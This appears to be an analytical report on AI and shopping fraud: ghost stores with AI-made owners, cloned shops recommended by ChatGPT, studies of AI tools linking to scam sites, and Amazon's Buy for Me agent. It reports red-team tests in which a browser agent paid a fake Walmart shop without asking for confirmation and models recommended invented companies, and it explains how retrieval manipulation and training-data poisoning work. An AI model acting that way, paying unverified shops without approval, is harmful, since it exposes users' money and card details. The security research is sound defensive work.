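Consumer NZ's *How to get your money back from 'ghost stores'* (2026) describes a failed attempt to get a refund in New Zealand. Anna paid NZ$124 for two "premium cotton" dresses from a shop called Elyse Auckland, but they were not cotton. Customer service offered her discounts on further purchases before agreeing to a return, to an address in China. She paid NZ$66 to post the parcel, which came back some weeks later because the recipient had refused it. In total, she lost NZ$190.

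Even an honest refund would have left Anna with only NZ$58 after postage. An offer of NZ$50 that let Anna keep the dresses would have been worth nearly as much. A distant return address therefore discourages most claims by itself, and the shop can still display a returns policy. The ACCC has also heard of shops that offer only a partial refund, and only if the buyer pays to send the item overseas.

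Meanwhile, people post bad reviews on Facebook and Trustpilot. The operator then tends to close the shop and open another under a new name, often one that includes a different suburb.

### What AI made cheaper

Much of this routine is older than language models, and AI has changed some steps far more than others.

| Step | Without AI | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Local name | Operator registers a web address with a place name | Nothing |
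| Owners and their story | Operator writes the story and finds photographs | Faces, shopfronts and stories take minutes |
| Product pictures | Operator copies them from suppliers or other shops | Little, because copying was already free |
| Advertising | Operator makes pictures or videos and pays to show them | Videos become cheap, but showing them costs the same |
| Delivery | Supplier posts the goods | Nothing |
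| Refund requests | Operator stalls, offers part of the money or ignores them | Replies could become cheaper |
| Starting again | Operator builds a new site | A new family and a new story cost almost nothing |

The best evidence of AI use comes from the United States. In *Visual investigation*, a report for ABC News, Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues (2026) found dozens of online retailers that used AI-made pictures and videos to pose as struggling craftspeople or shopkeepers. George's Caps, Henry's Caps and Walter's Caps each offered the remaining stock of a hat maker who was supposedly retiring after decades in the trade. Detection tools classified a clothing shop's picture of its own storefront, with shattered glass and police tape, as entirely AI-made. On TikTok, four different men in what looked like the same garage recited the same script about the lamps they made, which would have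 taken four actors without AI.

A representative of George's Caps did not tell ABC News whether George exists, but defended the caps and objected to the assumption that foreign-made goods are inferior. The objection is fair, and a dropshipper can sell such caps legally. The story of George and his retirement is deceptive because it gives buyers a false reason to pay more. Denny Svehla, a musician in Illinois, added a tip when ordering caps from a similar advertisement, then learned that they were coming from mainland China.

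A generated portrait of an invented owner can also be harder to expose than a stolen one, because nobody will recognize themselves in it except by coincidence. If an operator takes a portrait from somebody else's website, a reverse image search may find the original, and the person in it may complain, as a customer did in Singapore when Lambency Detailing used her name.

Some operators still leave signs that their images are AI-generated. A watch shop called "Harry – Melbourne" advertised an artisan owner, and Mortimer found that his portrait was AI-generated just by right-clicking on it. The ACCC also advises buyers to check a picture's web address, which can indicate that AI made it. This is the same kind of mistake as leaving AI refusals in Amazon product titles, and an operator can prevent it by renaming the image file.

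Advertising costs limit the comparison with Amazon's bulk listings. An Amazon listing may appear in search results for free, but a new shop with no regular customers has to pay Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, for ads to attract nearly all its visitors. It therefore spends far more than one cent per product, however cheap the text. AI probably helps most when a shop closes, because it can invent the owners and story that the next one needs, which makes removal less of a setback.

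People appear to have made the important decisions in these schemes, including the decision to lie. None of the evidence from Australia or the United States shows an AI agent choosing the goods or inventing the closing-down sale by itself. But most of the operators are unidentified, so outsiders can't see how they divide the work between people and software.

### How many there are, and how many use AI

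No figure exists for the share of ghost stores that use AI. The ACCC included AI-generated pictures of owners in a list of ten warning signs but didn't say how often it had seen them. *Misleading 'ghost stores' haunting Australian consumers*, a report by Wong for the news agency AAP, says "many" ghost stores use AI. The American investigation looked for shops that used AI, so the dozens it found can't be used to estimate the share.

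The number of ghost stores is also uncertain. The ACCC estimated that it had received at least 360 reports about 60 online retailers in the first half of 2025. Guardian Australia identified more than 140 ghost stores that used Shopify's software, according to *Business owner takes legal action over ghost store scammers*, an article in the Australian trade magazine *Jeweller*. Even if all 60 of the ACCC's retailers were among those 140, the ACCC would have had no reports about roughly 80 of them. Both figures are counts of shops rather than operators, and one operator may run a dozen shops.

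Mortimer wrote that researchers and government agencies had not yet had time to measure what the shops cost buyers and honest retailers. The nearest official figure covers online shopping scams of every kind. The University of Melbourne's *We love a good sale... so do scammers* reports that the ACCC's figures for 2025 included 19,662 such scams, of which 9,628 led to losses totaling A$8.6 million. The average loss was nearly A$900, almost eleven times the price of a discounted Everly Melbourne dress, so much of the money must have gone to other kinds of fraud.

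Most buyers are probably missing from the complaint figures. People who overpay for a poor dress may not report it because they received something, the sum is small, and they may not realize that the boutique never existed.

### What the warnings and letters achieved

The ACCC can issue a public warning notice without going to court. It must have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of certain parts of the consumer law, and be satisfied that somebody has suffered or is likely to suffer harm and that a warning is in the public interest. This is much quicker than a lawsuit, but the warning identifies a shop by name, and the operator of a ghost store can easily change the name.

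The ACCC also wrote to Meta and Shopify, asking them to scrutinize the operators and take appropriate action. Both companies replied but objected to publication, and the ACCC declined to release the letters, Jeweller reported. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what the companies promised with what they did.

Meta said that it removes offending content once it identifies it, and that ghost stores are an "adversarial space" in which operators keep changing tactics, according to Jeweller's *Consumer watchdog issues new warning about ghost stores*. The article also cites a Guardian story that reports of scam advertisements on Meta's services had fallen by more than half in 15 months. This could mean there were fewer scams, or that fewer people bothered to report them. Ord's opinion piece for Jeweller, *Don't hold your breath, no one is coming to save us*, mentions a Sydney woman in her seventies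 whose account was suspended after she reported a scam to Meta.

Ord argues that Meta has no incentive to act because the shops pay it for advertising. This overstates the case, since Meta loses if users stop trusting its advertisements, but the revenue may be large. RetailWire's *As AI-Backed Fake Retailers Pollute the Internet, What Are the Solutions?* cites Meta data from late 2024 suggesting that scam advertisements brought in 10% of its revenue. Ghost stores would account for only part of that, if Meta counted them as scams at all.

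The Australian reports contain no public explanation from Shopify of what it did about the four named shops or the Guardian's list.

Ghost stores continued to operate after the warnings. In June 2026, Jeweller's *Ghost stores scammers come for Tasmania's retail market* (2026) reported a rise in ghost stores aimed at Tasmanians. Two weeks later, CFJC Today's *Fact File* (2026) described fake Canadian boutiques using the same scheme. New Zealand's Commerce Commission received 268 complaints about ghost stores in 2025.

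### Why an operator abroad is hard to punish

Australian law covers these sellers. The consumer guarantees, rights that buyers have automatically, bind foreign companies that sell to Australians even if they have no premises in the country, as Jones Day's *ACCC Conducts Sweep of Online Statements for Compliance With Australian Consumer Law* (2025) explains. But the law is hard to enforce, and Stephen Nowicki of the Consumer Action Law Centre told Wong "there's very little you can do". A regulator would have to find out who runs the shop, serve court papers on them in another country, win, and then collect the money there. By then the shop may have changed its name several times.

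Two cases against ordinary retailers show how much enforcement depends on having someone to pursue. The ACCC sued the mattress seller Emma Sleep in December 2023, and in 2026 the Federal Court imposed A$15 million in penalties, half on its Australian company and half on its Southeast Asian one, for misleading claims about savings and limited-time sales (The Lawyer Mag, *Federal Court slaps bedding supplier Emma Sleep with $15m pecuniary penalty*). In September 2026 the ACCC issued James Lane and Vuly fines of A$59,400 over sales that ran past their advertised end dates. Vuly's countdown timer had restarted twice (Rijo, 2026, *ACCC fines James Lane and Vuly $59,400 over sales*). A ghost store whose sale "ends tonight" every night misleads buyers in much the same way and also invents a history for itself, but it has little reason to fear a fine. In the cost formula, F is large for Emma Sleep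 and close to zero for a shop whose owner nobody can find.

A court can sometimes make the store builder identify a shop's owner. In 2020 an Australian judge ordered Shopify to name the person behind a shop selling goods with the Aboriginal flag (O'Neill, 2020, *Shopify must hand over Aboriginal flag seller's details, rules judge*). Somebody still has to bring a case for each shop, which makes sense for a rights holder with a valuable design but hardly for the buyer of one dress. The name may also be of no use, for example if the owner is a holding company with no assets in Australia.

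A chargeback, in which the buyer's bank takes the payment back from the seller's account, is more promising because it works across borders. Nowicki warned that the outcome is less clear for ghost stores than for outright scams, because the buyer did receive a product, but Consumer NZ recommends chargebacks for goods that were not as described. Both can be right. Anna could show that "premium cotton" was false, but "high quality" is a matter of opinion, and the shop's false claim to be in Melbourne isn't about the dress. Operators who avoid checkable claims about the goods will probably lose fewer chargebacks, even if they invent everything they say about themselves.

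The ACCC has apparently not taken any ghost store operator to court since the notices, and it has not announced refunds for the buyers. In November 2026 it began its latest check of Black Friday sales, which will cover emails and social media for the first time and look at countdown timers and misleading testimonials (Kelly, 2026, *ACCC targets Black Friday emails, socials*). The inspectors may well find ghost stores, but the check doesn't make it easier to fine their owners.

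### Making the advertising platform responsible

Because the operators are out of reach, attention has turned to the companies that carry their advertisements and host their shops. The ACCC's most important test of an advertising platform's liability began in 2022, when it sued Meta over advertisements that used well-known Australians to promote cryptocurrency and money-making schemes. The ACCC alleges that Meta itself misled the public by publishing the advertisements, and that it aided and abetted the advertisers or was knowingly concerned in their conduct.

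The case has moved slowly. In September 2025, three years after it began, the judge dismissed an application by Meta and allowed the ACCC to amend its claim (Abraham, 2025), so the two sides were still working out what the case covered. A win for the ACCC would help only partly against ghost stores, because a famous person can tell Meta that they never endorsed a scheme, but a fake boutique that says it is closing looks like a real one, and Meta could not tell them apart without checking the business itself.

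That check could be simple. The ACCC tells buyers to look up a shop's name on the national business register, and Meta could ask for a registration number before running an advertisement that claims a shop is in Melbourne. Some operators would use a real firm's number, so Meta would also have to confirm that the advertiser controls that firm. This would take honest small businesses some time, but Meta wouldn't need software that recognizes AI-made pictures.

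Existing law does not clearly require it. A Senate committee heard that current rules do not address the role of digital platforms in scams, and Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 7* gives the ACCC's view that consumer law is "not well-suited" to such services. According to *ACCC declines to probe marketplace sellers CHOICE flagged in complaint* (Rijo, 2026), the Treasury is now leading a reform of marketplaces' duties, but the debate concerns unsafe products such as button batteries. Those duties might not apply to Shopify, which hosts separate shops rather than running a marketplace.

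### A poster designer sues Shopify

A lawsuit filed against Shopify in May 2026 could clarify what a store builder has to do once someone has told it about a particular shop. Ryan Billington, a 20-year-old designer, sells posters worldwide from New Zealand through his own site. He alleges that two shops built with Shopify copied "substantially all" of his designs, and he lists 3,929 instances of copying. *Poster designer sues Shopify in Australia over ghost stores* (Drecksler, 2026) names the shops as Clutch Posters and Audible Posters. None of the accounts of the case mentions AI.

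Billington sent Shopify 45 infringement notices about copycat sites. He says he supplied proof of ownership, including his original design files, and kept receiving standard legal replies. On 23 April his solicitor asked Shopify's lawyers to remove the shops and, according to the court documents, got no answer. On 13 May he filed a copyright claim against Shopify and the two shops in the Federal Circuit Court in Brisbane.

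Both shops went offline nine days later, one day after journalists contacted Shopify. The timing suggests that publicity or the lawsuit got the shops taken down when 45 notices had not, though the owners may have closed them themselves. Shopify declined to comment. No defense, hearing or ruling seems to have become public by early December 2026.

Billington is probably suing the store builder as well because the shops' operators may be impossible to find. He is also better placed to sue than most victims of ghost stores, since he alleges thousands of infringements of his own work, while a buyer who loses A$80 will not hire a lawyer.

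### What a ruling could settle

The published accounts give only the outline of his claim. Under Australia's Copyright Act, a person infringes copyright by copying a work in Australia without permission or by "authorizing" someone else to do so, according to the High Court of Australia's *Real Estate Tool Box Pty Ltd & Ors v. Campaigntrack Pty Ltd*. Authorization seems the more natural claim against a company that only hosts the copier's shop. To decide whether someone authorized an infringement, a court must consider in particular how much power they had to prevent it, their relationship with the infringer, and whether they took reasonable steps to stop it.

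On Billington's account, all three factors favor him. Shopify can switch a shop off, it has a commercial relationship with the merchant, and it had 45 notices and a solicitor's letter to act on. Knowledge also matters under the American law used against Rytr, although that law is different, and the complaint lacked this kind of evidence. It did not allege that anyone at Rytr knew what the company's customers were doing.

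Earlier Australian cases give him some support. In a 2019 dispute over the Hells Angels' insignia, the Federal Court found that Redbubble could be liable for what its users did. Redbubble is a site where users upload designs for sale on products. *Giving Redbubble hell* (Foley and Middleton, 2019) identifies the platform's functions and its degree of control over users' content as important factors. Shopify is further removed from the sale than Redbubble, because each merchant runs a separate shop under its own name. The most useful question this case could settle is whether that distance protects a store builder that has received specific notices.

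Shopify has reasonable arguments too. A notice is only an accusation, and a store builder can't easily tell which of two poster sellers drew a design first. The English case between the fashion sellers Shein and Temu shows the risk of believing every accusation. Shein first complained about 2,559 product listings, but it couldn't document who owned many of the photographs, so only five samples were left by the trial. In August 2026 the judge dismissed all of Shein's copyright claims and upheld Temu's claim for damages over listings taken down under earlier court orders, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shein v Temu*. A platform that acts on every complaint will sometimes close down an honest seller, and dishonest competitors will learn to send complaints.

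Billington's position on ownership is simpler than Shein's if he drew the posters himself and has the files. But he works in New Zealand and Shopify is a Canadian company, so he has to connect the copying with Australia, perhaps by showing that the shops offered the posters to Australian customers. He may also win little money. After Pokémon's successful claim against Redbubble in 2017, Fehrenbach and Foulsham (2018) noted in *Pokémon wins battle against Redbubble in Federal Court Stadium* that brands struggle to recover substantial sums unless they can prove a loss. And if Shopify settles, there will be no ruling for others to use.

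### Shops that copy nobody

Even a complete victory for Billington would not stop most of the deception described above. A boutique that sells generic dresses under an invented name may not infringe anyone's copyright. Some shops copy photographs from real retailers, who could send notices as Billington did. But if the operator generates the pictures with AI, no photographer has a claim, which is another way AI makes a ghost store safer to run.

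For such shops, the notice would have to come from a regulator. Shopify already has a similar agreement with consumer authorities in Europe. It takes down shops they report for breaking consumer law and builds the required contact details into its shop templates, according to the Dutch regulator ACM's announcement, *Shopify to take down fraudulent online stores from its platform*. In 2025, the ACCC made a looser request, asking Shopify to scrutinize operators and take "appropriate action".

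An Australian version could remove a named shop in days without finding its owner. The template would help less, because an operator can enter a false address. Aluné, a supposed New York lamp boutique in the ABC News investigation, gave an address between Chanel and Versace, where reporters found no trace of it. The regulator would also have to send a new notice each time an operator reopened under a new name, unless Shopify used merchants' payment details or other records to refuse the operator a second shop.

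## Copies of real shops that turned up in ChatGPT's shopping answers

Unlike a ghost store, which invents a business, a cloned shop copies the name and page design of a real retailer that people already trust. It does this to take payments or card details from customers who think they have reached the genuine site.

The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2026, and the clothing chain Next absorbed it. In June, Ask Silver, a free British service that checks suspected scams, reported that ChatGPT was recommending cloned shops that used the retailer's name. According to Futurism, a request for "popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags" brought up the fake shops. Anna Jones of Ask Silver told the Guardian that the retailer no longer had an official website, but customers were probably still searching for one.

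The clones offered discounts of up to 80%, TechSpot reported, and their addresses combined the retailer's name with a plausible addition such as "official" or "london". Ask Silver also found a copy of the website of Dunelm, a home furnishings retailer, with one extra letter in the name. According to *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a warning from Ask Silver and the British enforcement body National Trading Standards, such sites take payment for products that never arrive and get hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations. The warning does not explain how the visitors were counted.

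Ask Silver found the clones because members of the public had sent it sites to check. So the discovery depended on shoppers who were already suspicious.

In Tom's Guide's *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT*, Amanda Caswell describes ordering a swimsuit and a pair of shorts at half price from what looked like a swimwear company's official site. When nothing came, she contacted the real company, which had no record of her order. Caswell covers AI for a living and had written about how easy it is to clone a website, so inexperienced shoppers are not the only ones at risk. In a statement added to the article, OpenAI acknowledged "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in ChatGPT's shopping results and said it had acted on those it had identified and was improving its safeguards.

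National Trading Standards advised shoppers to check that a site is genuine before buying. Its warning mentions no arrest, prosecution or refund, so, as far as it shows, the buyers bore the loss.

### Poisoning or ordinary search ranking

Jones suggested that somebody might have "poisoned" the language model behind ChatGPT, and National Trading Standards stated as fact that criminals are doing this. The evidence suggests that ordinary search ranking is a more likely reason the copied shops appeared in ChatGPT's answers.

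ChatGPT can answer a shopping question from what its language model learned in training, which stays fixed until OpenAI trains the model again. It can also search the web and have the model write an answer from the pages it finds, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A poisoning attack targets the training. The attacker publishes documents in the hope that an AI company will collect them, that its filters will let them through, and that the trained model will behave differently when its input contains certain words. To exploit the search, a fraudster only needs a page that the search finds and the model treats as reliable.

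National Trading Standards based its claim on a 2025 study by Alexandra Souly and others, which found that a fairly small number of malicious documents can poison even the largest models. This means an attack is feasible, but it isn't evidence that anyone attacked ChatGPT to promote a fake handbag shop.

The clones appeared as sources for ChatGPT's answers, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026). This favors the search explanation, because it is what happens when a tool finds pages on the web. The timing also favors it, because a search can find a new site within days. If the fraudsters were exploiting the collapse in January, as Jones thought, a training attack would have had to get their documents into a new model within about five months. Once the retailer's official website had gone, the clones also had less competition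 in searches for its name. Reduced competition can't be the whole explanation, because Dunelm was still trading.

Experiments also show that models can recommend a fake company without anyone tampering with their training. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes a test by the marketing agency Fractl, which put an invented company next to five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of the nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs, and two others did so less often or with caveats. No model could have learned about the company in training, since it did not exist. However, the researchers put the company into the results themselves, so the test did not cover how a fraudster would get a fake company into real search results.

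That step can be easy when few pages compete to answer the same question. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports that in February 2026 a technology journalist published a page on his own website calling himself the best in his profession at eating hot dogs, and that several major search engines repeated the claim. Almost as few pages may compete to answer a question about a closed shoe retailer's handbags.

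The clones' operators may still have written their pages with AI tools in mind. Netcraft, a British internet security company, cites a Fudan University study of search engines that use language models. The study found that these engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional search spam, but that text written for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers. The doubled rate may still be low, but a fraudster with thousands of pages needs only a few to get through. AARP, the American organization for older people, quotes a researcher who calls this practice "AI content poisoning". The word "poisoning" probably causes some of the confusion, because placing a page where an AI search will pick it up doesn't change the model itself.

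Asking the same model the same question with web search switched off could help show whether the cloned shops came from its training or from search. Training would be the likelier source if the model still named the shops, and search if it named them only with search switched on. National Trading Standards reports no such test. The source affects the remedy, because OpenAI can remove a site from its search results at once, while a flaw in the model may last until the next round of training.

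### How often AI tools link to bad shops

Two companies measured this in 2026 and found very different rates. Netcraft asked four AI tools questions such as "How do I access my {brand} account online?" about several of the world's largest banks and retail brands. Podqi, which protects brands against counterfeits, asked three tools where to buy the products of 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, gives the fullest account of Podqi's study.

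| | Netcraft, June 2026 | Podqi, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity |
| Questions | How to reach login pages and online services | Where to buy a brand, including other sellers and regional sites |
| Answers collected | 2,905 | 6,795 |
| What counted as bad | Live sites that attackers controlled | Impersonators, sellers of suspected counterfeits, abandoned web addresses |
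| Answers with a bad link | 1.7% | About 9% |
| What the company sells | Detection and removal of fraudulent sites | Protection of brands against counterfeits |

Netcraft also gives a second figure, which is that 0.28% of all 20,706 links were malicious. The two percentages describe the same results. There were about 58 malicious links, spread over about 49 answers, and an average answer contained seven links. If each link had a 0.28% chance of being malicious, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in an answer with seven would be

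1 − (1 − 0.0028)^7 ≈ 2%

which is close to the 1.7% that Netcraft found. The figure for answers is the better guide to how often a user faces a malicious link. The figure for links is closer to the risk of clicking one at random, though people don't click at random, and in one of Netcraft's examples the first link in Copilot's answer led to a fake Wells Fargo login page.

Podqi's rate is about five times Netcraft's, but the two studies counted different things and asked different questions, so the gap doesn't show that the problem grew fivefold over the summer. Podqi included abandoned addresses, which are harmless unless a fraudster registers them, and sellers of suspected counterfeits, who may at least send something. Netcraft counted neither. Large banks and retailers have well-known official sites, which makes a wrong answer less likely, whereas a request for alternative sellers or a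 regional site can lead the tool to search more widely. Questions about international delivery and regional sites produced risky links in 16% of Podqi's answers, sometimes because the tool had made up a regional shop for a brand that had none. Risky links were about twice as common for lesser-known brands as for famous ones.

Of the 9% of answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment, and 9% advised against it, according to *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026). About 5% of all answers therefore recommended a risky site outright. In one of these, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

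Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its risky answers, the highest share of the three. That still leaves about 6% of all its answers with a risky site and no warning. Perplexity also did worst in Netcraft's test, and because the two studies were quite different, their agreement is better evidence of a real difference than either result alone. Perplexity responded to Podqi's findings by saying that it scores highly in independent tests and that no service is perfectly accurate.

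The share of answers that included risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between Podqi's two rounds of questions in September. The AI companies may have blocked some of the sites, or the sites may have closed, but either way a figure for one month soon goes out of date.

Both companies benefit if brands worry about fake sites, so what they choose to count needs more scrutiny than their arithmetic. Podqi includes harmless dead addresses, which raises its total, but it has a reason to do so, because a fraudster who buys such an address inherits the recommendation. Netcraft's narrower count also fits its business, because it offers to remove live attacks.

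Neither company reported putting the same questions to an ordinary search engine, so the studies cannot establish whether AI tools send more people to fake shops than search results do. But a chatbot that recommends a shop makes part of the choice that a search engine, by listing ten sites, leaves to the shopper. Neither study measured how many people followed the links or lost money. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a famous American bank ran a much smaller risk than someone looking for the British site of a little-known clothing brand.

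### When the agent does the buying

In both studies, the shopper still decided whether to click and pay. *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (CBS News, November 2026) warned that the agents many shoppers will rely on often cannot tell a copy from a real shop. The best-known test of whether agents can do this is more than a year old.

In 2025 the browser security company Guardio made a fake Walmart shop, with product pages and a checkout, by giving one prompt to Lovable, an AI tool that builds websites from written instructions. The researchers opened the shop in Perplexity's Comet browser and told the browser's agent to buy an Apple Watch. Guardio's *Scamlexity* reports that the agent found the watch, put it in the basket, filled in the saved address and card details, and completed the order without asking for confirmation.

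The agent did not do so every time. In some runs it refused because something seemed wrong, and in others it stopped and asked the user to complete the checkout. The test shows that the agent could give a card number to a fake shop, but not how often this happens, because Guardio says only that it ran the test "multiple times".

The researchers also opened the fake shop for the agent. Guardio justified this by pointing out that people reach such shops through misleading advertisements, spam and search results. The test therefore covers a customer who has already fallen for an advertisement and asks the agent to finish the purchase. An agent that had to find a watch itself might have gone straight to the real Walmart.

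Guardio noted that Google Safe Browsing, a list of dangerous sites that browsers use to block pages, did not stop the purchase. This is weak evidence against the list, because Guardio had only just made the shop and nobody had reported it. A second test gave stronger evidence. Guardio emailed Comet a link to a real phishing page that imitated a bank, which the list had not flagged after several days online. Comet opened the page and helped the user fill in the login form.

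*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a newer test of more models, in which nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times in total and bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus never did. If all nine had the same number of attempts, the other eight averaged about 42%. The test only partly answers Guardio's question, since a genuine shop can also advertise a fake deal, but it shows that the choice of model mattered a great deal. Fractl's experiment also suggests this, because only Claude Fable 5, the newest model it tested, consistently left out the invented company and explained that it could not verify the company.

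The risk to a customer who leaves the whole purchase to an agent depends on how likely the agent is to reach a fake shop and how likely it is to pay once there. Podqi's figures help estimate the first probability and Manic's the second. Multiplying 5% by 37% would give just under 2%, but that estimate would be unreliable because the studies tested different tools on different tasks, and a company looking for mistakes chose Podqi's questions. A better estimate would come from letting current agents shop on the open web, with cards that the researchers control, and counting how many orders go to cloned shops.

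### What AI adds to a cloned shop

Someone who clones a real shop needs a language model less than the operator of a ghost store does, because they can copy the retailer's name, descriptions and photographs. Even so, some operators of fake shops were using language models by 2024.

Netcraft (2024) reported that the number of fake online shops rose by 135% before the 2023 holidays. It also found that the number of domains hosting them rose by 110% between August and October 2024, to a record level. Tens of thousands of the sites ran on SHOPYY, a Chinese store builder, and Netcraft identified more than 9,000 new ones there between 18 and 21 November 2024, according to the security news site SC Media. The operators used language models to reword product descriptions, often from Amazon, and to add terms that people search for. Rewording makes a copied page look original, which may help it rank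 higher in search results.

This evidence doesn't show how much of the growth came from AI. Fake shops multiply every autumn because the number of shoppers rises. Language models were available in both years, so neither percentage comes from a time before them. A store builder that makes it easy to open thousands of shops would also help fraudsters even if people wrote all the text. The 9,000 domains are better understood as evidence of bulk production, whether people or AI wrote the text.

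AI tools now also do work that used to take some skill. Harrison Tang, co-founder of the data company Spokeo, told CBS News that AI has made building websites much easier, and Guardio's fake Walmart shop, made with one prompt, supports this. Netcraft's 2026 study describes a fake shop that impersonated the American department store Kohl's, apparently using AI-generated pictures. An AI search tool recommended it when asked for the official Kohl's website. One AI system may have helped make the shop while another, connected to it only through the open web, sent it customers.

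Fraudsters can also find customers without chatbots. *Beware sneaky copycat shopping websites* (Ramsey, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the consumer group Which? found a network of scam shops by following one dubious advertisement for a fake Marks & Spencer site. A clone can appear in paid advertisements, ordinary search results and AI answers at the same time, so removing it from one of them only reduces its sales.

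People set up these shops to steal, and nothing in the evidence suggests that an agent chose Russell & Bromley as a target or ran the clones. The consequential choices made by software were on the buyer's side, when ChatGPT picked the sites to recommend and Comet decided to pay.

### Taking sites down, checking merchants and listing real shops

National Trading Standards leaves much of the checking to the buyer. It advises buyers to look for misspelled addresses, poor grammar, low-quality images and missing company details, and to use a scam checker such as the one from Ask Silver, which helped to write the warning. Checking the address still helps, but grammar is a less useful sign now that fraudsters can copy or generate perfect text. When Caswell went back to the fake swimwear site to look for mistakes, she still found it well written and professional. The only sign she had overlooked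 was the lack of a contact page.

Netcraft recommends that brands watch for impersonators and get their sites removed. Speed matters most, as an invented example shows. Suppose a clone gets 200 visitors a day, one in a hundred buys something, and each buyer spends £60. The clone takes £120 a day, so if the address and hosting cost £20, the operator recovers that in four hours. The operator makes a profit of £1,180 if the site is removed after ten days, and £220 if it is removed after two. The faster removal prevents most of the harm, but the operator still has good reason to open another shop.

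Somebody also has to request removal. A retailer that is still trading notices a copy when customers complain about orders it never received, as the swimwear company could when Caswell called. After an insolvency, there may be no customer service team to take the call. The obvious company to look out for copies of Russell & Bromley now would be Next. It could also publish a page at the retailer's old web address saying where to buy the brand's goods, which would give search engines and chatbots a correct answer to find.

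A removed site may also leave a dead link like those Podqi counted, so AI companies would have to drop the link as well as wait for the site to disappear.

Payment checks could instead stop the operator from collecting the £120. A cloned shop that charges cards needs an account with a payment company, which could check whether the applicant has the right to use the shop's name. For a shop called Russell & Bromley, searching the company register and calling Next would probably be enough to find out. A payment account is harder to replace than a web address because it requires an identity and a bank account, so closing one hurts the operator more. If the payment company also holds a new merchant's takings for a week or two, the first complaints may arrive before the operator gets the money.

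An operator can get past a single check at the start by applying with an innocent-looking shop and changing the site later. The check also doesn't work against a clone that only collects card details, since that clone never needs to charge anybody. National Trading Standards describes clones that take payment, while Landymore describes Ask Silver's finding as copies that steal banking information. Both kinds probably exist. A stand-in card number like the one ChatGPT Wallet uses is a better defense against the second kind, because a thief cannot reuse it elsewhere. With one, a customer could still lose £60 on shoes that never come, unless the bank returns the money.

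With a list of verified shops, an AI tool would not have to judge each site by its appearance. When a user asked for a named brand, the tool would link only to addresses the brand had confirmed. The list would help small brands and regional sites most, but they are the hardest to cover. Large brands have staff to register their addresses and already do better in Podqi's study. The list would also need to record closures; otherwise, it would still have included Russell & Bromley's address after January.

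Verifying brands does not catch ghost stores, because they don't impersonate real brands. The security company F-Secure found that ChatGPT repeated a suspicious boutique's claims of a 70% retirement sale with only six sweaters left, and added just a mild caution about its reviews. An AI tool could follow Claude Fable 5's example and leave out any company it cannot verify. But that would also exclude honest new shops, which look much like invented ones until they have customers and reviews. When the shopper makes the decision, a warning next to the link would be a fairer compromise. An agent that buys without asking would need a firmer rule, such as getting approval before its first payment to any shop that is not on the list.

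## Amazon's Buy for Me: product pages made by an AI agent without the shops' consent

In 2025 Amazon began copying product pages from real shops without asking them first. It did this so that its customers could buy the shops' goods, whereas fraudsters who clone a shop take the customer's money and often send nothing. Shop Direct, which started in February of that year, adds products from other websites to Amazon's search results. Buy for Me, an AI agent that followed in April, orders some of those products for the customer.

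### How another shop's product became an Amazon page

Amazon's software collects the description, pictures, price and ratings from a shop's website, and Amazon shows them on its own page. The company refreshes the details regularly and "may modify these", according to its help page for merchants, quoted in Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s AI agents spark backlash from retailers* (2026) reports that AI systems also check whether the price and description are right and the item is in stock.

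A customer who taps "Shop Direct" goes to the shop's own site, while one who taps "Buy for Me" confirms the address, taxes, delivery charge and payment method on Amazon's checkout page. The agent, which uses Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude models, then fills in the checkout form on the shop's site. Under the arrangement Amazon announced at launch, the shop handles delivery, returns and customer service. Amazon takes no commission.

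| Step of selling | Who or what did it | Person involved for each item |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goods | Amazon's software | None |
| Writing the page | Amazon's software, from the shop's text and pictures | None |
| Showing it to customers | Amazon's search | None |
| Gathering reviews | Amazon's software, from the shop's ratings | None |
| Taking payment | Agent, through the shop's checkout | The customer, who confirms the order |
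| Delivering | The shop | The shop's staff |
| Handling complaints | The shop | The shop's staff |

Amazon did not mention any staff checks of the pages in its announcements. Shop Direct covered more than 100 million products by March 2026, too many for anyone to have read every page, so the first person to look closely at a page was probably a customer.

People at Amazon decided to include shops that had not signed up, and software applied that decision to each product, much as a bulk seller's script applies one instruction to a list of names. Buy for Me still comes closer to a selling agent than the furniture listings with chatbot refusals in their titles, because software also picked the goods and completed the sales. Amazon has not explained how the software picks goods, so it is unclear how much of that step involves an AI agent and how much is ordinary data collection.

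### What the shops found

Angie Chua, who founded the stationery brand Bobo Design Studio in California in 2016, had always avoided selling on Amazon. In late December 2025 she noticed orders from unfamiliar email addresses that contained "buyforme" and Amazon's name. Many were for products that had sold out or been discontinued. Amazon's page for one of her vinyl stickers showed a pair of pants, which she has never sold. Amazon told Modern Retail that it does not generate AI images of a brand's products, so the picture's origin remains unexplained.

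Other shops had similar trouble. Hitchcock Paper, a stationery supplier in Virginia, received dozens of orders for a stress ball it does not sell, SiliconANGLE reported. Emi Moon, who runs the digital art brand Peachie Kei, found her entire catalog on Amazon, including the gift cards. The British business news site BusinessCloud, citing the Financial Times, reported that two sellers had received orders for goods that were out of stock, wrongly priced or mislabeled.

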